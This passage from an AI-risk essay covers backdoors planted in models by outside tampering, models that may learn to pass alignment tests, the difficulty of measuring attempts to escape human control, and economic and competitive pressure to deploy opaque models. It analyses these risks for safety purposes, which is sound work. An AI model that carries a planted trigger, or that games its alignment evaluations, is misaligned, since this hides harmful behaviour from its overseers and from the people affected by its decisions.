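The verdict covers models that develop harmful aims during training, but barely addresses outside tampering. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, but discusses it in less than one page of a section of more than 60 pages. Limited capability is also a weaker defence against tampering. A model with harmful aims of its own has to work out how to cause a catastrophe without getting caught, but a person who plants a backdoor can do that planning. The model then only has to carry out one instruction, as Hu and colleagues' small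 models did.

Even for misalignment, this reassurance will not last if models keep improving, and it is hard to tell when it will end. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time and information. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good results on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

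### The pressure to use opaque models

Capability also affects how willing organisations are to accept opacity. Suppose an opaque model saves a bank 5 million a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a hidden flaw that costs 1 billion. The expected loss is 1 million, so the bank gains 4 million a year on average. If a stronger model saves 50 million a year and is ten times as likely to have the flaw, the expected loss rises to 10 million but the average gain rises to 40 million, so the bank has a stronger reason to use the more dangerous model. The bank may also ignore any part of the loss that would fall on customers.

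In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition has a similar effect on AI developers. He thinks every leading company invests too little in safety because falling behind is too damaging. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei lists decisions that he says hurt Anthropic commercially, including support for California's AI safety law and strict safeguards against biological weapons. His critics point out that the company also dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility.

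Companies do not always give in to the pressure. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. This suggests that visible failures can make companies more cautious. A backdoor that nobody has found would not have that effect. These examples and arguments do not measure how the pressure changes as models improve.

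More capable models can also reduce the need to rely on an opaque model for decisions. A lender could ask one to design a scorecard or write an ordinary program, have people check the result, and then use it to make lending decisions. The check would still matter because a compromised model could hide a flaw in the program, but people could at least read what they were checking.
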